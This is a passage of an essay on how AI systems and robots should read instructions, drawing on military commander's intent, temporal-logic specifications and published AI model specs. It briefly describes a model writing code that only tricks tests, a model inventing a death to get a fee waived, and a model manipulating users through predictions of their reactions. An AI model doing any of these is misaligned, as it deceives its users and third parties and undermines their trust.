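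This is Lieber's regress with a way to stop it. Logicians agree about what G requires because they share a practice, which is uniform enough that nobody notices it. Practices about mess vary more, since one family leaves its shoes in the hall and another finds this disgusting. Custom can settle much of what people think intent settles, but only where people share the custom.

### The pencil marks

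Suppose a commander orders a robot to paint a shelf as soon as practical and not to make a mess. The robot finds a column of pencil lines on the side panel, with dates and children's names beside them. The commander didn't mention them. He may have forgotten them, he may want them painted over, or they may be the only record of how tall his children were. The robot might manage in five ways without working out which of these is true.

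One way to do without the commander's intent is to fix everything in advance. This assumes that somebody can list the situations that will matter and find out what the commander wants in each. ER-LTL makes an exception easy to add but does not help anyone think of it. If the labelling function has no atom for children's heights, the robot cannot tell the pencil lines that record them from other marks on old paint, and it provably obeys its formula when it paints over them. A designer could add a rule against painting over writing, but the robot would then leave the carpenter's measurements showing too. The method works much better in places where engineers control what can turn up, such as a lift shaft, than in a kitchen.

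Public norms do better, but relying on them means assuming that a community has a view about the case and that the commander's wishes are not unusual. Most people would probably say that a reasonable helper leaves the side panel unpainted and asks about it, so the robot still has to consult the commander. Being reasonable when working for someone is largely a matter of trying to find out what he wants. Norms can replace the commander's intent for the child on the stairs, where everyone has a claim to help. For the pencil lines, they mostly supply a fallback. If the commander can't be reached, the robot should leave the panel alone, because it can paint the panel later but can't restore the lines.

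A program could instead rely on what is statistically normal, but it would have to count the right kind of case. Pencil marks on shelves are usually a carpenter's, and painters cover them. Dated pencil lines with names beside them are usually children's heights, and families tend to keep them. Both generalisations may be accurate, but they lead to opposite actions. The narrower one is better because names and dates are a clue to why somebody would mind. A model trained on enough examples might learn that clue unprompted, but it could not distinguish a family that has copied the heights into a notebook from one that has not.

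The commander can also delegate the decision. If he doesn't mind, for instance, which end of the shelf the robot starts from, any choice is right and the robot needs no model of him. The pilot with the failed headset doesn't need a model of the people at Robinson who wrote "at pilot's discretion" either, because he wants a safe landing for his own sake. Waldron's driver can also use his own practical reasoning. A robot has no interest of its own in the pencil lines, so when it has discretion over them, it can either apply a rule that somebody wrote, which fixes the answer in advance, or try to work out what the commander would want. If the children's grandmother is in the house and the robot lets her decide, she works out what he would want instead.

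The remaining option is for the robot to ask the commander, who can then decide on the spot. This assumes that he is reachable and that the robot recognises there is a question. ClarifySTL asks its questions before the task, when nobody has seen the side panel. A robot that asked before every irreversible act would have to ask about each brushstroke, because dried paint is hard to remove. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, warns that confirming trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. After approving many brushstrokes, the commander could approve the side panel without considering it.

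The robot therefore has to choose which questions to ask, so it needs some idea of what he might care about. This idea can be much cruder than the one it would need to answer the questions itself. It has to recognise that dated lines with names may matter to somebody, but it doesn't need to know how much they matter to him. A short list of triggers, such as writing, photographs and animals, might be enough, and even a behaviorist genie could use one. With that list, it would stop for the pencil lines but sand away a dent that the family had grown fond of.

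### Orders that state their purpose

Armies have long given orders to people they may be unable to reach. From the eighteenth century, battles became faster and more spread out, so commanders had to leave more decisions to subordinates. They began to state the intent behind an order to guide those decisions. The practice regained prominence in US Army doctrine in 1982.

Stephen Townsend, the general then in charge of the Army's training and doctrine, said in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that orders have to be clear and simple enough for people to carry out without continuous communication, and that leaders at every level have to recognise when a plan is failing. The Lightning Press' guide to the doctrine, *Mission Command*, gives examples of what goes wrong, such as the enemy behaving differently than expected, a route becoming impassable, or a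 unit using up its supplies too fast.

Any competent planner could foresee each of these problems, but planning for their combinations is harder. If 20 things may or may not go wrong, there are more than a million combinations, and nobody can write an order for each. One temporal logic formula can cover many combinations if each problem can be handled separately, but the right response to one problem may depend on another. For example, a unit that is short of fuel may need to respond differently to a blocked road.

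The intent therefore supplements the order. As long as the order fits the situation, subordinates can carry it out and rely on other units to do the same. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* calls for initiative, informed by a shared understanding of the commander's intent, when existing orders no longer fit or when unforeseen threats or opportunities arise. Subordinates then interpret on the spot the intent that the commander wrote down in advance.

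A written statement of intent is another text, so Lieber's regress applies to it too. Armies deal with this by training people together. The Army's principles of mission command include trust, competence and shared understanding as well as commander's intent. It is less certain how well the system works in practice, since the Army's article about Townsend includes the remark that some people see a significant difference between the doctrine and what happens. But armies probably would not have adopted such a demanding system if detailed orders had been enough.

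Battle management languages are meant to express military orders in a form that computers can process. The same language is intended for real troops, simulated troops and future robots, and it builds an order from answers to who, what, when, where and why. How much detail an order needs depends on who receives it. An experienced officer can work out how to take a bridge, while a robot that cannot plan needs each movement spelled out.

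Hieb and Schade (2007) set out to extend one such language to commander's intent. They observed that there was no well-established method of modelling intent. They also observed a tension between making the language unambiguous, so that machines could process it automatically, and making it expressive enough to convey a commander's goals and his idea of the operation.

*BML* (2009), a set of slides, follows a US field manual in dividing intent into an expanded purpose, key tasks and a desired end state. In its example, the end state has three main parts. The Swedish harbour of Oxelösund is operational, and friendly ships can use it without risking attack. Skavsta airport is usable, and direct fire, surface-to-air missiles and mortars cannot affect it. The brigade has at least one main supply route open from the harbour to the airport.

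If there are three main roads between them, a translator could write part of this in LTL:

F G( harbour_usable ∧ airport_usable ∧ (open₁ ∨ open₂ ∨ open₃) )

The formula gives a planner much more freedom than a list of movements would. If one road is blocked, the planner can open another without new orders. However, the planner's designers still have to define "usable", and such a definition can easily miss something. The slides' list of weapons, for example, omits small drones, which can close a runway. A program that defined airport_usable by that list would report success even with drones over the runway, while an officer would rely on the general requirement that aircraft can use the airport.

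The formula also fails if all three roads are under water and a railway still runs, because no plan can satisfy it until a road reopens. A brigade that knew the purpose of the supply route would load the trains. An engineer could write that purpose as a formula too, such as requiring 200 tonnes a day to reach the airport, and the planner would then find the railway by itself. This would be an improvement, but 200 tonnes of drinking water would satisfy the new formula even when the aircraft were short of fuel.

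### What AI developers ask of their models

Companies that build language models now publish long documents on how the models should treat instructions, and these documents combine several of the five methods. OpenAI's 2025 document was meant partly to prevent misunderstandings, such as a model deleting all the files when a user said "clean up my desktop". It set some limits that no user can remove and ranked the sources of instructions, with the company above developers and developers above users. When a request was unclear, the model was to assume that the user's goals resembled those of "an average, reasonable human being", and to ask when that was not enough.

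It also had two strengths of default. Users could override the stronger kind only by saying so explicitly. Context could override the weaker kind, called a guideline, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrode the guideline against swearing. In ER-LTL, the user would have to write each exception as a rule.

For long tasks, the document comes close to a formal command language. It recommends recording what the model may do in a semi-structured form, with fields such as allowed_tools, latest_time and max_cost, and a free-text field for additional details. In its example of a London business trip, the model proposes values for the open parameters, a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to make the bookings, and asks the user, who is the commander here, to confirm them. An ordinary program can then check that the cost stays below $4,000. It can't check the free text in the same way, so that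 part of the instruction depends on how the language model interprets it.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains Anthropic's choice between rules and judgement in terms much like Kaplow's. Clear rules are predictable and make violations easy to identify, but situations often arise that the rules' writers did not anticipate. Anthropic generally prefers judgement and keeps firm rules mainly for cases where errors would have very serious consequences or where people might try to manipulate the model.

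Askell and colleagues say the model should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want new content. If a programmer asks for changes so that the tests don't fail, the model should infer that he wants working code, and should not write code that only tricks the tests. If it can't find a real solution, it should tell him. It should also avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

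OpenAI moved further in this direction on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that more capable models have to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The reorganised document rests on five values. The first is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are keeping harm low, being honest and open, respecting people's agency, and caring about them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

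In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revised spec rejects two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people did not fully anticipate, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has made.

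Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report, describes several of the new examples. In one, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking. If the bank details change one month, the model has to stop, even though the invoice meets every condition the user stated. In another, a user has told the model to keep him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check that he wants an exception, but if he orders cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask. A formula that banned all orders for sweets would treat the cake and the cupcakes alike, because only the user's reason for the ban distinguishes them.

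In a third case, a user wants the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but customer service makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee. The user might have been delighted with the lie, but honesty rules it out, so even a document founded on intent needs norms that do not come from the commander.

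The model can also show its guesses. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example in which someone is comparing job offers and has said in the past that predictable hours matter to her. The model may use this if it states the assumption and lets her correct it. This is a way of asking that takes her less effort, because she has to reply only if the guess is wrong. It works for a comparison that she will read before she acts, but not for paint that is already on the shelf.

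Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The cupcake example fits this description. A harder case would be a request for an office party cake when the user will probably eat half of it himself. Mowshowitz also reports that users can now override the rule about controlling side effects, which they could not do before. This makes sense if what counts as a harmful side effect depends partly on what the user wants.

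These documents use intent differently from an army. A subordinate whose orders no longer fit the situation can take a new objective if it serves the commander's purpose. OpenAI's model must get approval before going beyond the agreed limits, even when doing so would serve the user's interests. This caution is more practical for a model because a user is usually easier to reach than a general in a battle. It also reflects how much less people know about the model's judgement than about that of an officer with 15 years' service. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully behave as its document describes, and Anthropic admits something similar about its own, so both documents are better evidence of what the companies want than of what their models do.

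### Whether a language model has avoided modelling minds

A language model can often tell what "don't make a mess" requires in a kitchen, although it learned from text and nobody gave it a theory of the commander. One might therefore hope that it follows instructions using only its knowledge of words and kitchens, with the benefit of understanding but without the dangers that the behaviorist genie is meant to avoid.

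Arbital's own requirements count against this. To enforce the restriction, designers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was trying to model a human, including when it modelled something humans had partly affected. Text is an extreme case, since people's beliefs and wishes influence almost every sentence they write. A system that learns to predict text is likely to pick up regularities in those beliefs and wishes. Askell and colleagues expect their model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because human text had such a large role in its training.

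Recanati's view leaves some room for the hopeful answer. If people usually respond to words without reasoning about the speaker, a program may do so too, so a correct response to "put the kettle on" is no evidence that it represents anybody's mind. A better test uses an instruction whose correct execution depends on a false belief. Suppose the commander put the white paint on the left of the cupboard and the blue on the right, and his daughter swapped the tins while he was out. When he comes back, he says, "Use the tin on the left." A program that follows only the words uses the blue paint. One that uses the white, or mentions the swap, has taken account of what he believes, however it works internally.

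Current language models can usually handle a story as simple as this. Whether they understand it in anything like the way a person does matters for one of the dangers on Arbital's list, that a detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. It matters less for manipulation, because a machine only has to predict well enough how the commander will react to what it tells him.

OpenAI's revised document calls for much the same ability, since the model is meant to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to overlooked consequences, or to a chance to think again. A model that can do this well could also work out what to leave unsaid. As a safeguard, OpenAI restricts how the model uses its predictions by requiring honesty and leaving decisions to the user. The designers of a behaviorist genie would instead prevent it from forming such predictions.

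An engineer could try to combine the two by using them at different times. A language model would write the specification, including a long list of exceptions and triggers for questions, and the commander would approve it. A simple controller with no model of anyone would then do the painting. Arbital describes a related design, an AI with known algorithms whose makers have kept it from becoming good at modelling humans, and warns that it would need sustained human monitoring, especially if it tried to open a new domain of human modelling every second and somebody had to check each one. The paint controller would be far simpler and much easier to trust. But it could not work out anything about the commander that was not in the list, so it would paint over the children's heights unless the language model had included pencil marks.
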